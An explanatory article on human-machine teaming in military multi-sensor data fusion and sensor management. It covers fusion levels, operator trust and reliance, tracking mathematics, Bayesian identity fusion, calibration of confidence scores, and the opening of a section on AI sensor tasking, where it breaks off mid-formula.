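# Human-machine teaming in multi-sensor data fusion and sensor management

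## What are sensor fusion, sensor management and human-machine teaming?

Military surveillance crews watch the sea, the air and the ground with several sensors at once, including radars, cameras, and receivers that pick up other parties' transmissions. Sensor fusion, or data fusion, means combining the reports from those sensors into one estimate of what is present and where it is. Sensor management means deciding which sensor observes what, when, in which mode and for how long. Software now does much of both jobs. In human-machine teaming, people and this software share the work, and each depends on what the other does.

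The basic unit of sensor fusion and sensor management is the track, the running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Fusion software updates a track whenever a sensor reports something new about the object. Sensor management starts from what is missing from a track. For example, a crew that knows where a ship is but not what it is wants a different observation from a crew that has lost the ship.

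### What each sensor measures and misses

A radar transmits a pulse of radio energy and times the echo. The range is r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the time between pulse and echo, so the echo from a ship 60 kilometres away returns after 0.4 milliseconds. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed at which the ship approaches or recedes, and successive echoes give its course. Radar works at night, through cloud and over a wide area.

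Radar is poor at identifying targets. A beam one degree wide is about a kilometre across at 60 kilometres, so in an ordinary search mode a frigate and a freighter each appear as a single blip, and the strength of the echo is only a rough guide to size. A radar also has to transmit, which gives away the aircraft or ship that carries it. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, because the energy spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. The pulse that reaches a receiver on the target has travelled only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, so the target can often detect the radar before the radar detects the target.

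Electronic support, the listening part of electronic warfare, uses that same advantage. A receiver that transmits nothing measures the direction, frequency, length and spacing of the pulses that arrive, and software compares those measurements with a library of known emitters. A match can narrow down the class of a warship, since some weapon-guidance radars exist only on particular classes. But a single receiver at a single moment gives a bearing and no range, and it cannot detect a ship that isn't transmitting. A match also identifies the transmitter, not necessarily the ship. Many warships carry the same commercial navigation radar as merchant vessels, so a captain who wants a warship to pass for a merchant vessel can switch off its other transmitters.

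An imaging sensor, such as a daylight camera, an infrared camera or an imaging radar, produces pictures that show features like a gun on the foredeck or a stack of containers. These are often enough to tell what kind of ship it is. But the sensor's view is narrow. A camera zoomed to a one-degree field covers about 700 metres of sea at 40 kilometres and nothing outside it, so a person or a program has to choose where it points. Cloud and fog block a daylight camera's view and usually degrade an infrared camera's. Imaging radar works through both, but using it means the aircraft is transmitting again.

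The case for fusing the three rests on the fact that their blind spots mostly fall in different places.

### A contact at sea

For example, the crew of a maritime patrol aircraft might have a radar contact 60 kilometres away, moving at 14 knots. The contact is either a warship or a cargo vessel, and either could travel at that speed. The aircraft has an electronic support receiver that covers the whole horizon and one camera that covers only part of it at a time. The crew also needs the camera to examine several other contacts, and cannot do so while it is pointed at this one.

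Mistakes are costly in both directions. If the crew takes a warship for a cargo vessel, it may fly within reach of the ship's missiles. If it takes a cargo vessel for a warship, it may in wartime pass a civilian crew's position to somebody with orders to sink warships. (The example leaves out the Automatic Identification System, the transponder with which merchant ships broadcast their name and position. Real crews do use it, but a ship can switch it off or broadcast a false identity.)

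### The levels of fusion

People who build fusion systems mostly describe them using numbered levels. These come from the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defence body whose data fusion subgroup drew up a model in the late 1980s. In *Evolution of the JDL Model*, Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023) tell its history as insiders and claim little authority for it: "We made it up." The early model had four levels, for objects, situations, threats and the fusion process itself. A revision in the late 1990s added a Level 0 for raw signals and broadened "threat" to "impact", so that the model would also fit civilian uses.

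In 2004–05 a working group of the International Society of Information Fusion produced the best-known successor. It is usually called the DFIG model, after the Data Fusion Information Group, though Steinberg and colleagues spell it DIFG. The table uses the DFIG names given in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Fusion at the Edge* (Munir and colleagues, 2021), with examples from the invented patrol.

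| Level | Name | Concerned with | On the patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Data assessment | Signals and pixels | Software sorts a jumble of incoming pulses into separate trains, one for each emitter |
| 1 | Object assessment | One object's position, motion and identity | Radar echoes and an emitter's bearing go into one track: 14 knots, heading south-west, probably a cargo vessel |
| 2 | Situation assessment | Relations between objects | The contact keeps a constant distance from two other vessels, as an escort would |
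| 3 | Impact assessment | Consequences of what the parties do or plan | On present courses the aircraft will come within missile range in ten minutes, if the contact has missiles |
| 4 | Process refinement | The sensors and the processing: sensor management | The camera turns to the contact for twenty seconds and then to the next one |
| 5 | User refinement | The operator's part: what people see and ask for | The operator calls up the picture behind the identity estimate and puts this contact ahead of the fishing boats |

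There is also a Level 6, mission management, which Munir and colleagues define as controlling assets, planning routes and setting goals within social, economic and political limits. For the patrol, that would be the decision to send the aircraft to this stretch of sea.

Most of the warship question falls under Level 1, which contains two problems. Steinberg and colleagues define data fusion as combining data to estimate the states of entities, and they point out that a system must first work out which data are relevant to which estimate. Suppose the receiver picks up a military radar on a bearing that passes through two radar contacts. The emission is strong evidence about one contact and no direct evidence about the other, and the software has to decide which contact it applies to before it can do any arithmetic with probabilities.

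Information can flow between the levels in any direction, and Steinberg and colleagues warn against reading the numbering as a fixed sequence in which signals become objects and objects become situations. For example, if the contact is sailing in formation with two ships that the crew already knows to be warships, that Level 2 finding changes the Level 1 estimate of the contact. Machine-learning methods can also skip levels and infer a situation directly from measurements, without forming tracks.

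Level 4 causes a different confusion because authors disagree about what belongs in it. In the DFIG model, it is part of resource management, which here means choosing sensor tasks. Steinberg and colleagues separate estimation from control, so their Level 4 covers only the system's assessment of itself, such as whether its radar and camera are aligned. They move the choice of tasks into a parallel set of management levels. This separation has some merit, since a system can be good at judging that its camera is misaligned but bad at deciding where to point it, and a single label for both hides the difference. Still, the DFIG usage is common, which is how "process refinement" came to mean sensor management.

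In *Reclassifying Fusion*, Passmore counts at least ten naming schemes in use at once, so "Level 2" may mean situation assessment, feature fusion or decision fusion, depending on the author. Passmore is proposing a replacement and so has a reason to make the existing schemes look confusing, but the advice to ask contractors what their "Level 2 fusion" estimates is sound enough.

### Why the operator got a level

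The original JDL model placed the operator outside the process, as the person who received the results at the end. Level 4 adjusted the sensors, but the model did not specify whose needs those adjustments should serve. A controller can tune a radar for two different objectives, to keep its tracks as precise as possible or to answer the question that worries the crew. For example, ten precise tracks of fishing boats do not help a crew that wants to know about one possible warship.

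Erik Blasch, then at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and his colleagues proposed a Level 5 in the early 2000s to include the operator in the model. They described the operator as both a customer whose needs should drive the sensors and an expert whose knowledge can improve the estimate. The proposal was contentious, and in *DFIG level 5 (user refinement) issues supporting situational assessment reasoning*, Blasch (2005) described a field that was splitting into two groups, one pressing for more automation and the other advocating the role of the user. He later argued more strongly for the user in *Decisions-to-Data using Level 5 information fusion* (Blasch, 2014), holding that completely automated systems are "not realizable" and that efficient decisions therefore require user refinement.

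That is a claim about what machines can do, and such claims become outdated. *Machine Learning/Artificial Intelligence for Sensor Data Fusion* (Blasch, Pham and colleagues, 2021), which came out of a 2019 conference panel, makes a narrower claim that methods that learn from data can establish where and when something happened but not why or for whom, which threat assessment requires. In its account, the operator therefore chooses among the sensor opportunities (Level 5), and the software manages the resources that carry out the choice (Level 4). The panel met before today's language models, which readily give reasons why something happened, whether or not those reasons are good.

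Another argument for Level 5 is that even a perfect fused picture has to reach a person with limited attention. *Issues and Challenges in Situation Assessment (Level 2 Fusion)* notes that a region may yield a great deal of data, and that an overload of it makes the user's reasoning worse. Somebody therefore has to decide what goes on the screen. Munir and colleagues define user refinement largely in these terms, as adapting who has access to information and how the system displays it.

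The DFIG model assigns "explicit" fusion to machines and "tacit" fusion to people, which Steinberg and colleagues, who include Blasch himself, call "a bit anthropocentric". They see no fundamental reason why a machine could not assess situations, or why a person could not do Level 1 work, as radar operators did for decades with a grease pencil. Their own diagram shows users outside the fusion process but notes that people may perform any function within it. This seems right in theory, because a level describes a job and the user is one candidate for doing it. In practice, though, engineers who ignored the user built systems that people found hard to use, and a numbered box for the user in the reference model at least makes the omission visible.

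### More data than people can examine

Armed forces want software to do more of this work mainly because they collect more data than their people can look at. In February 2026, Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands the US Army's Second Multi-Domain Task Force in Europe, said the modern battlefield is "swimming in sensors and we are drowning in data". He added that no headquarters could hold enough people to process it all (transcript in Wright, 2026, *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*).

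Pickler's unit plans for 1,500 targets a day, or one every 58 seconds around the clock. The command set this figure as a goal for a large war, and nobody at the roundtable presented it as a measured workload. Pickler's own soldiers are developing the system he described. People still check its work at several steps, and the aim is for its output to match that of a room of analysts 90 to 95 per cent of the time. Matching output can still be wrong, since the software and the analysts can make the same mistake. Even at that rate of agreement, their output would differ on 75 to 150 of the 1,500 targets each day.

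The demand extends beyond fusion to sensor management. In 2026, the trade publication ExecutiveGov reported in *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data* that Lieutenant General Max Pearson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, had described experiments with automated target tracking and "predictive sensor tasking", in which software uses live data to work out where sensors should look next.

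Some buyers also specify what the operator should receive. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports on a solicitation for software that would fuse video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" and display results within five seconds of the data arriving. A fused confidence score is the probability or percentage that the system attaches to its conclusion about a track, such as "cargo vessel, 92 per cent". The solicitation leaves the human role open, since the alerts are to support analysts who take part in each decision, people who supervise from outside, or fully automated workflows.

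Connecting more data does not by itself relieve the overload, though. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior US Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected". He was speaking about pilots who will direct uncrewed aircraft in flight, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. Cropsey's remedy is to reduce what reaches the pilot to a few simple decisions. By contrast, Koch (2023), in *Perspectives on AI-driven systems for multiple sensor data fusion*, asks designers to guarantee that human decision makers always have full superiority of information, decision-making and options. It is hard to see how an operator could have full superiority of information over a system that is needed because there is too much information for any operator to handle. Designers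 can, however, choose which information the operator can get at quickly, and this choice largely determines whether the operator can catch a mistake.

### Agents, trust and reliance

In this field, an agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing sensor tasks in response to what it observes. A program that only merges radar echoes into tracks is fusion software, but it becomes an agent if it also decides to turn a camera from fishing boats to an unknown ship. The operator is the person who supervises the sensors and judges their output, whether their job title is sensor operator, image analyst, battle manager or pilot.

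*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines human-machine teaming as a partnership that pursues a shared objective through interaction and communication. It reserves the term "human-autonomy teaming" for cases in which people and autonomous agents have distinct roles and depend on each other. Here, "human-machine team" includes that mutual dependence, because it is the useful part of the definition for sensor work. On the patrol aircraft, the operator relies on the agent to watch all the contacts at once, and the agent relies on the operator to say which contact matters and to correct it when it has mistaken one ship for another. The agent's level of automation, meaning how much it may do without asking, is a separate matter, and a team can exist at several levels.

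Trust is the operator's attitude towards the agent, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the agent's output, or delegates the task altogether. Reliability is a property of the agent, so an operator can trust an agent that is unreliable, and many accidents with automation begin this way. Chen and colleagues blur the distinction between trust and reliability when they describe trust in automation as an agent's "reliability in uncertain conditions".

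Operators may also rely on an agent more or less than they trust it. An operator who rates the agent highly on a questionnaire may still check every identification with the camera because squadron rules require it. Another may think poorly of the agent but accept everything it proposes because eleven contacts are waiting and there is no time to do anything else. Researchers therefore cannot tell how people would use a system solely from how much they say they trust it.

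Overreliance, also called automation bias, means accepting the agent's output when the operator should have checked or overridden it. For example, the agent labels the contact a cargo vessel at 92 per cent, and the operator accepts this and sends the camera elsewhere. The ship is actually a warship, and a ten-second look would have revealed its gun. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring the agent's output when it is right. For example, the agent correctly reports a cargo vessel, but the operator does not believe it and keeps the camera on the ship for five minutes while a warship passes on the other side of the aircraft.

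A confidence score of 92 per cent is well calibrated if about 92 in 100 conclusions with that score are correct, so even a well-calibrated agent will sometimes call a warship a cargo vessel. An operator who accepted that answer was not necessarily overrelying on the agent, even though it turned out to be wrong. That depends on how much effort a check would have taken, how serious a mistake would have been, and whether anything on the screen gave reason for doubt. An operator's trust is also called calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability. The operator can hardly achieve this from the score alone if the score itself is poorly calibrated.

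## How does a machine combine radar, electronic and image data?

Fusion software turns raw signals into an identified track in five steps. It detects objects in each sensor's data, converts the detections to a common time and set of coordinates, matches them to tracks, estimates where each object is and how it is moving, and works out what the object is. Each step treats the previous step's output as correct, or nearly so, so an early mistake can reach the operator's screen looking like any other result.

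### Detection

A radar receives echoes from waves as well as from ships, so the software needs a threshold. The traditional method is the constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector. It averages the strength of the echoes around each cell of the radar map and reports a detection if the cell's own echo exceeds that average by a set margin. With a false alarm probability of one in a thousand per cell, a map of 100,000 cells still produces about 100 false detections in every scan. A higher threshold removes most of them but also misses small and distant ships.

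CFAR detection works badly in rough seas, where the echoes from waves vary sharply from one cell to the next. In *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar*, Sweeney, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced the CFAR detector with a transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, but kept a conventional tracker. In simulations with three moving targets, the CFAR detector rarely found all three when their echoes were only about twice as strong as the clutter, while the transformer version tracked them with low error. The transformer version took 0.66 seconds per scan, compared with 0.27 for the CFAR version. The test was fairly easy, since they trained and tested the network on simulated clutter and kept the targets well apart.

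### Alignment in time and space

Sensors report at different moments, and each one measures relative to its own position and pointing direction. The patrol crew's contact, at 14 knots, moves about 72 metres in ten seconds, so a ten-second-old position is wrong by that distance. The aircraft might cover a kilometre in that time, and the software has to correct for that too. Errors in angle are often worse. If the aircraft's heading reference is wrong by one degree, a contact 60 kilometres away appears about a kilometre to one side of its true position, where there may be another ship.

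Engineers can measure such offsets before a mission, but the offsets drift. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review of fusion on civilian vessels, lists pitching and long-term vibration as causes.

### Association

The software must next decide which report belongs to which track. A recent civilian system shows the usual method. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NavEYE*, fused radar, camera and Automatic Identification System (AIS) data from a ship sailing among the islands off Zhoushan in China. To compare a radar contact with an AIS contact, their software calculates

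D = √(ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ)

where Δ is the list of differences in latitude, longitude, speed and course, and S contains the variance of each. The effect is to measure every difference in units of its typical error. For example, two contacts that differ by two typical errors in latitude and one in course, and in nothing else, have D = √(4 + 1), or about 2.2. The software rules out pairs with D above 3, a step called gating. It then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance.

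Committing to a pairing immediately is risky when ships are close together, and two older methods avoid doing so. Blasch and colleagues trace multiple hypothesis tracking to Reid at Lockheed and the joint probabilistic data association filter to Bar-Shalom at Systems Control, both among the first generation of fusion engineers. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several possible pairings until later reports favour one. Joint probabilistic data association, which *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking* (2025) sets out in equations, gives each candidate report a probability, weights its distance from the predicted position by that probability, and uses the weighted sum to move the track. Suppose one echo lies 400 metres ahead of the predicted position with probability 0.6, another lies 200 metres behind it with probability 0.3, and the probability that the radar missed the ship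 is 0.1. The weighted discrepancy is 0.6 × 400 − 0.3 × 200 = 180 metres ahead.

On the Zhoushan data, Liu and colleagues report that 83 per cent of their method's radar-AIS pairings were correct, compared with 58 per cent for joint probabilistic data association and 41 per cent for multiple hypothesis tracking. However, joint probabilistic data association found more of the true pairs (84 per cent, against 80 per cent for Liu's method), so part of the difference comes from how readily each method makes a pairing.

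Their results for matching camera images to tracks are more worrying for the patrol crew. Using bearing alone, the software matched 76 per cent of ships correctly in open water but only 13 per cent in a narrow channel, where several ships often lay in nearly the same direction. Adding an estimate of distance raised the figures to 97 and 75 per cent, but about one match in six across all the scenes was still wrong. The researchers also chose separate settings for each type of scene and used all their images for testing, so accuracy would probably be lower on a new stretch of water.

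Electronic support is open to the same mistake because a single receiver does not provide distance. Even if the receiver measures the signal perfectly and the library identifies it correctly, the software can still assign it to the wrong ship.

### State estimation

Once the software has matched a report to a track, it updates its estimate of the ship's position and velocity. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which dates from 1960 and alternates between two steps. Let x be the estimate and P its covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain each part of the estimate is and how the errors in different parts are correlated.

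Predict: x′ = Ax and P′ = APAᵀ + Q

Update: K = P′Hᵀ(HP′Hᵀ + R)⁻¹, then x = x′ + K(z − Hx′) and P = (I − KH)P′

In the predict step, A moves the ship's estimated position forward at its last known velocity, 432 metres in a minute for the patrol's contact. Q adds uncertainty, because the captain may have turned or changed speed. In the update step, z is the new measurement, R is its covariance, and H picks out the quantities that the sensor measures, such as position but not velocity. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1.

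Li (2026), in *State Estimation*, explains the update as a weighted average of the prediction and the measurement, with more weight on the less uncertain one. The Kalman gain, K, sets the weights. For example, suppose the predicted position along the ship's course has a typical error of 300 metres, and a radar measurement with a typical error of 400 metres puts the ship 400 metres further ahead. Then K = 300² / (300² + 400²) = 0.36, so the estimate moves forward by 0.36 × 400 = 144 metres. The new estimate has a typical error of 240 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the measurement.

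This improvement depends on having the right variances. Liu and colleagues checked their position estimates against a GPS logger on a ferry. Radar alone had an error of about 215 metres and AIS alone about 87 metres. Averaging the two with fixed weights gave an error of 100 metres, worse than AIS alone. The Kalman filter reduced the error to 78 metres, and their own method, which gives radar less weight as distance increases, reduced it to 70.

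A single motion model also does badly when a ship manoeuvres. Many trackers therefore use an interacting multiple model (IMM) filter, which runs several models side by side, for example one for steady motion and one for turns, and weights each by how well it has been predicting. *IMM-based Multiple Object Tracking using a State Prediction Neural Network* (2026) proposes adding a transformer trained on radar tracks to the set, so that the physical models remain available when the transformer predicts poorly.

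### Raw data, features or finished decisions

Designers can combine the sensors' data at different points in this chain. If they fuse raw data, the software combines signals before it detects anything. Two radars that each receive an echo too weak to cross the threshold may find the ship if the software adds their signals first. But this requires very accurate alignment and a lot of communication capacity. It also suits sensors that measure similar things, since there is no obvious way to add a radar pulse to an image pixel.

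Feature fusion combines data at a stage between raw measurements and final decisions. One part of a neural network turns each sensor's data into a set of numbers that describe it, called features, and another part learns how to combine them. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (Meng, Quan and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to optical and radar images of land. Its network compares the features from the two images and gives more weight to the radar where they disagree strongly, because the disagreement is usually caused by a cloud in the optical image. Feature fusion can detect combinations that no single sensor would reveal. However, it needs training examples in which all the sensors observed the same scene, and it is hard to tell afterwards which sensor was responsible for an answer.

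The third option is to let each sensor's software finish its work and pass on only a conclusion, such as "warship", with a probability. This uses little communication capacity, engineers can replace one sensor without redesigning the rest, and the operator can inspect each conclusion separately. But it discards detail, such as the fact that half the ship was behind a squall. Fusing conclusions can also accumulate errors. *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) reports that a combined radar and camera tracker took in the false detections of both sensors and did not match the two sets of detections effectively.

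At the two ends of the chain, where the data are complicated, learned models have mostly replaced hand-built methods for finding objects in images or radar maps and recognising what they are. In the middle, they more often supplement the older mathematics. *Radar Tracker* (2025), for instance, adds learned descriptions of objects to geometric matching. Liu and colleagues use a neural network to find ships in video but match and fuse by formula, partly because learned matching needs more labelled data and computing power than a ship is likely to have. This fits the division Blasch and colleagues described in 2021, in which conventional fusion estimates a few quantities, such as position and speed, and machine learning handles high-dimensional data. Feature fusion is the main exception, since one network performs several stages.

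### Identity fusion with Bayes' rule

A target's movement is evidence of its identity, as are its emissions and appearance. For example, a ship that accelerates to 35 knots is unlikely to be a freighter. *Multi-target Joint Detection, Tracking and Classification Based on Generalized Bayesian Risk* (2018) uses movement this way when it combines radar with electronic support.

The simplest way to combine evidence about identity is Bayes' rule in odds form:

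odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a warship are the probability that the contact is a warship divided by the probability that it is a cargo vessel. The likelihood ratio is how often this evidence would appear if the contact were a warship, divided by how often it would if the contact were a cargo vessel. For example, an image classifier that labels 80 per cent of warships and 10 per cent of cargo vessels as "warship" has a likelihood ratio of 8 for that label.

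Suppose one in ten contacts like this one in this stretch of sea is a warship. The machine then receives the radar's estimate of the ship's size, followed by a match in the emitter library and the image classifier's result.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a warship | Probability of a warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sensor evidence | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Radar size estimate | 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
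| Emitter match | 6 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Image classifier | 8 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

None of the three sensors is conclusive on its own. With only the image classifier, the odds would be 8 to 9, a probability of 47 per cent. The final figure is high because the ratios are multiplied together.

### Double counting

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each one measures what the new evidence adds to the evidence already counted. Suppose engineers gave the image classifier the emitter label as an extra input to help it with blurred pictures. Its answer would then partly repeat the emitter match. Once the software has counted the match, the classifier's answer of "warship" has a ratio of only 1.5, because the classifier would often have given that answer from the label alone.

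The correct odds are 2 × 1.5 = 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent. But nobody has updated the fusion software to reflect the change, so it still multiplies by 8 and displays 94 per cent. An operator who trusts this figure expects about one in 17 such contacts to be a cargo vessel, when the actual rate is one in four.

The problem in this example comes from mixing two of the designs above. The classifier fuses features, and the software after it fuses decisions as if they were independent. The emitter match is correct and the classifier may well be more accurate than before, so every part will pass if engineers test them one at a time.

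Double counting also happens between platforms. An aircraft sends its identification of a target to a ship, the ship combines it with its own data and sends back the result, and the aircraft counts its original evidence again as if it were new. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) calls this "data incest" and marks the formula for multiplying such beliefs together as wrong. The error can grow in a network because the same evidence may circulate many times.

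The thorough remedy is to record where each piece of evidence came from and remove any information that two reports share. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that exact fusion requires this record for every item sent or received. This is hard in a network of old and new equipment from different manufacturers, and harder still with a neural network, which may have absorbed the shared information during training.

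Another remedy is to assume the worst. Covariance intersection combines two position estimates whose relationship is unknown, using

P⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

where ω is a weight between 0 and 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, fusing them would halve the variance to 0.5. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, since the second estimate might be a copy of the first.

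The same idea works for identity. Cautious software would take a weighted geometric mean of the emitter's ratio of 6 and the classifier's 8 instead of multiplying them. The result would lie between 6 and 8, giving a 67 to 73 per cent probability of a warship. That is close to the correct 75 per cent in the double-counting case, but much too low if the two sensors are independent and 94 per cent is right. Engineers who choose this method therefore give up much of the benefit of another sensor.

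*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) also recommends monitoring whether a filter's actual errors are as small as its stated covariance implies. This is practical for position, because every new radar echo tests the last prediction, and an overconfident track will soon show discrepancies larger than its covariance implies. There is no such routine test for identity, so the 94 per cent can stay on the screen for an hour uncontradicted, until somebody gets a good look at the ship.

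### What a fused confidence score means

Even without double counting, the 94 per cent depends on the prior probability that a contact is a warship as well as on the sensor data. The combined likelihood ratio in the example is 3 × 6 × 8 = 144. In waters where one contact in a hundred is a warship, the same evidence gives a probability of 59 per cent. Outside a naval base, where half of the contacts are warships, it gives more than 99 per cent. If a crew flies from one area to the other without changing the prior in the software, the score will be wrong even if every sensor works perfectly.

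The usual measure of whether scores are right overall is the expected calibration error. Engineers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total.

Meng and colleagues measured how well their network's confidence matched its accuracy when it labeled each pixel's land cover in M3M-CR, a set of paired optical and radar images with clouds. The network had a calibration error of 0.0046, meaning that its confidence and accuracy differed by less than half a percentage point on average. Three earlier fusion networks had errors of 0.0126 (CloudSeg), 0.0161 (FTransUNet) and 0.0420 (CMX). On cloudy pixels alone, the new network's error was 0.0053, compared with 0.0120 for CloudSeg.

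The authors attribute the improvement to their treatment of cloud, and they say that CloudSeg and FTransUNet are overconfident under it. This may be part of the explanation, but it can hardly be all of it, because CloudSeg's error was slightly higher on clear pixels (0.0133) than on cloudy ones. The new network was well calibrated, in that its scores fairly reflected how often it was wrong, but its accuracy, averaged over the types of land cover, was only 68 per cent.

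These results are good, but they are for land cover, and the training and test images came from the same collection. They show that learned fusion can be well calibrated under familiar conditions, but they provide little evidence about how it would work on warships.

An average can also hide problems with rare cases. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) studied models that diagnose patients from chest X-rays and medical records. Fusing the two made the models better at telling patients apart but did not reliably improve calibration. For one condition, the fused model's calibration error was 2.3 per cent overall but 25 per cent among the patients who had the condition. Part of that gap is unavoidable. If one contact in ten is a warship and software gives every contact a 10 per cent chance of being one, its scores are perfectly calibrated overall but far too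 low for every actual warship. Still, a patrol crew concerned with warships in particular can take little reassurance from a calibration figure computed mostly from cargo vessels.

### Other causes of wrong identities

An unfamiliar type of ship is a problem for most classifiers because they have a fixed list of answers whose probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. The example above has only two answers, warship and cargo vessel, so all the probability for a coastguard cutter or research vessel must be divided between them, and one may receive most of it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, still lists recognising inputs from outside the training data as future work. It calls for models to respond to such targets with a warning of high uncertainty instead of a forced answer.

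This problem is worse for foreign military equipment. Its owners do not supply training images, so researchers have few to work with, often from a limited range of angles and conditions. *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tests calibration methods on a 3,671-image version of MSTAR, a standard set of radar images of military vehicles. It identifies small training sets and differences between training and test data as significant obstacles to calibration.

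Liu and colleagues' ship detector illustrates how much suitable training data matters. Trained only on general photographs, it had an average precision of 58 per cent on their images. Further training on pictures of ships raised this to 91 per cent. An armed force can easily do this further training for merchant ships and its own fleet, but often cannot for the warships it most needs to recognise.

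Engineers cannot solve the problem just by adjusting the confidence scores, because the usual adjustment needs examples with known answers from the conditions in which the system will operate. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that when researchers use examples from the original conditions instead, they still overestimate accuracy under the new ones. The error can also vary by class, size and region, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection under changed conditions. A score of 0.9 may therefore be about right for tankers and badly wrong for frigates.

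Stale database entries affect electronic support most. A ratio of 6 for an emitter match reflects which ships carried that radar at the library's last update. If merchant ships have since begun to fit it, the ratio should be close to 1, and the probability in the example should be 73 per cent instead of 94. A navy can also fit a radar that isn't in the library. If the software then treats the lack of a match as a sign of a civilian ship, it will underestimate the probability that the ship is naval. The calculation doesn't reveal that an entry is old, so the display would need to show the entry's date.

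Sensors also drop out. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) criticises earlier fusion methods for either failing when an input is missing or reporting the same confidence with less data. Its own method calibrates separately for each combination of available sensors and can return a set of possible answers, designed to include the true one at a chosen rate. If cloud blocks the camera, the crew might get "warship or cargo vessel", which reflects the uncertainty but is not very helpful for deciding where to fly.

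A smooth track can also conceal the loss of a sensor. When Liu and colleagues simulated the loss of AIS, switching directly to radar made the ship's position jump by 210 metres. Their method, which blends the old track into the new data, reduced the jump to 23 metres and kept the track closer to the ship's true position. But the larger jump was also a sign that something had changed, so the display now has to show the change in some other way.

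Finally, when sensors contradict each other, combining their probabilities can give a strange result. Suppose the camera's software gives 99 per cent to "frigate" and 1 per cent to "patrol boat", while the receiver's software gives 99 per cent to "freighter" and 1 per cent to "patrol boat". Multiplying the probabilities eliminates "frigate" and "freighter", because each has a zero from one of the sensors. That leaves "patrol boat" with 100 per cent, although both sensors gave it only 1 per cent. Lotfi Zadeh raised this objection, using a medical example, against Dempster-Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability that allows part of a sensor's evidence to remain uncommitted. Its standard rule discards conflicting evidence and scales up whatever remains.

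Researchers have since proposed many other rules. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them on a simulated electronic support receiver with 135 possible targets, where three in ten emitter reports are wrong. Its redistribution rule divides conflicting evidence among the identities involved instead of discarding it. At that error rate, reports often conflict, and the choice of rule can change which ship the system identifies.

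Much simpler systems can also hide conflicting evidence. In the patrol example, the radar's size estimate brings the probability of a warship to 25 per cent. If the emitter match then multiplies the odds by 6 and a clear picture of what looks like a container ship divides them by 6, the probability returns to 25 per cent. The screen shows the same number as when the crew knew almost nothing about the ship, although they now have two strong pieces of evidence, at least one of which is misleading. A captain disguising a warship could produce this pattern, so the crew would want to see the separate ratios as well as the combined probability.

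## How does an AI agent decide which sensor to use next?

Once the radar and the emitter match have brought the probability of a warship to 67 per cent, the agent can point the unused camera at the contact, take another radar look, or examine a different contact. It has to do one thing at a time because the same operator checks every result. Hero and Cochran (2011), in *Sensor management*, say the field exists because of limits like this. Sensor systems usually lack the resources to use everything all the time, so something has to choose, and it can use earlier measurements to choose better.

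Operators once decided mentally which sensor to use next. In *Hierarchical Collective Agent Network*, Zhu, Aldridge and Resha (2007) describe how the growing number of sensors and modes overwhelmed these operators. Zhu and colleagues judged software agents well suited to allocating and scheduling sensors, but not yet to managing the whole system.

### A decision under partial observation

The usual formulation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent cannot observe the true state of the world, such as whether the contact is a warship, so it uses a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state. For the patrol, the belief state is 67 per cent warship and 33 per cent cargo vessel, together with an estimated position and velocity. The possible actions are sensor tasks, such as pointing the camera at this contact for 20 seconds. A model of each sensor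 gives the probability of each result in each state, and a reward function scores the outcome.

If the agent takes action a and gets result z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s) = P(z | s, a) × b(s) / P(z | a)

where s is a possible state and b(s) is its probability beforehand. This is the same calculation that fusion software uses for identity, except that the result now depends on the chosen sensor task. The agent can therefore run it in advance, once for each result it might get, and compare looks that it has not yet taken.

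The agent also has to work within limits on time, energy and transmissions. A radar that spends two seconds on one ship has two seconds less for the rest of the sea. Energy matters most for small battery-powered sensors, which are the subject of *Sensor Scheduling for Energy-Efficient Target Tracking in Sensor Networks* (2010). A commander may also restrict or forbid transmissions to keep the aircraft hidden.

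### Expected information gain

A common reward is information gain, which *Information Theoretic Approaches* (2008) defines as a decrease in uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, in bits:

H(b) = −Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

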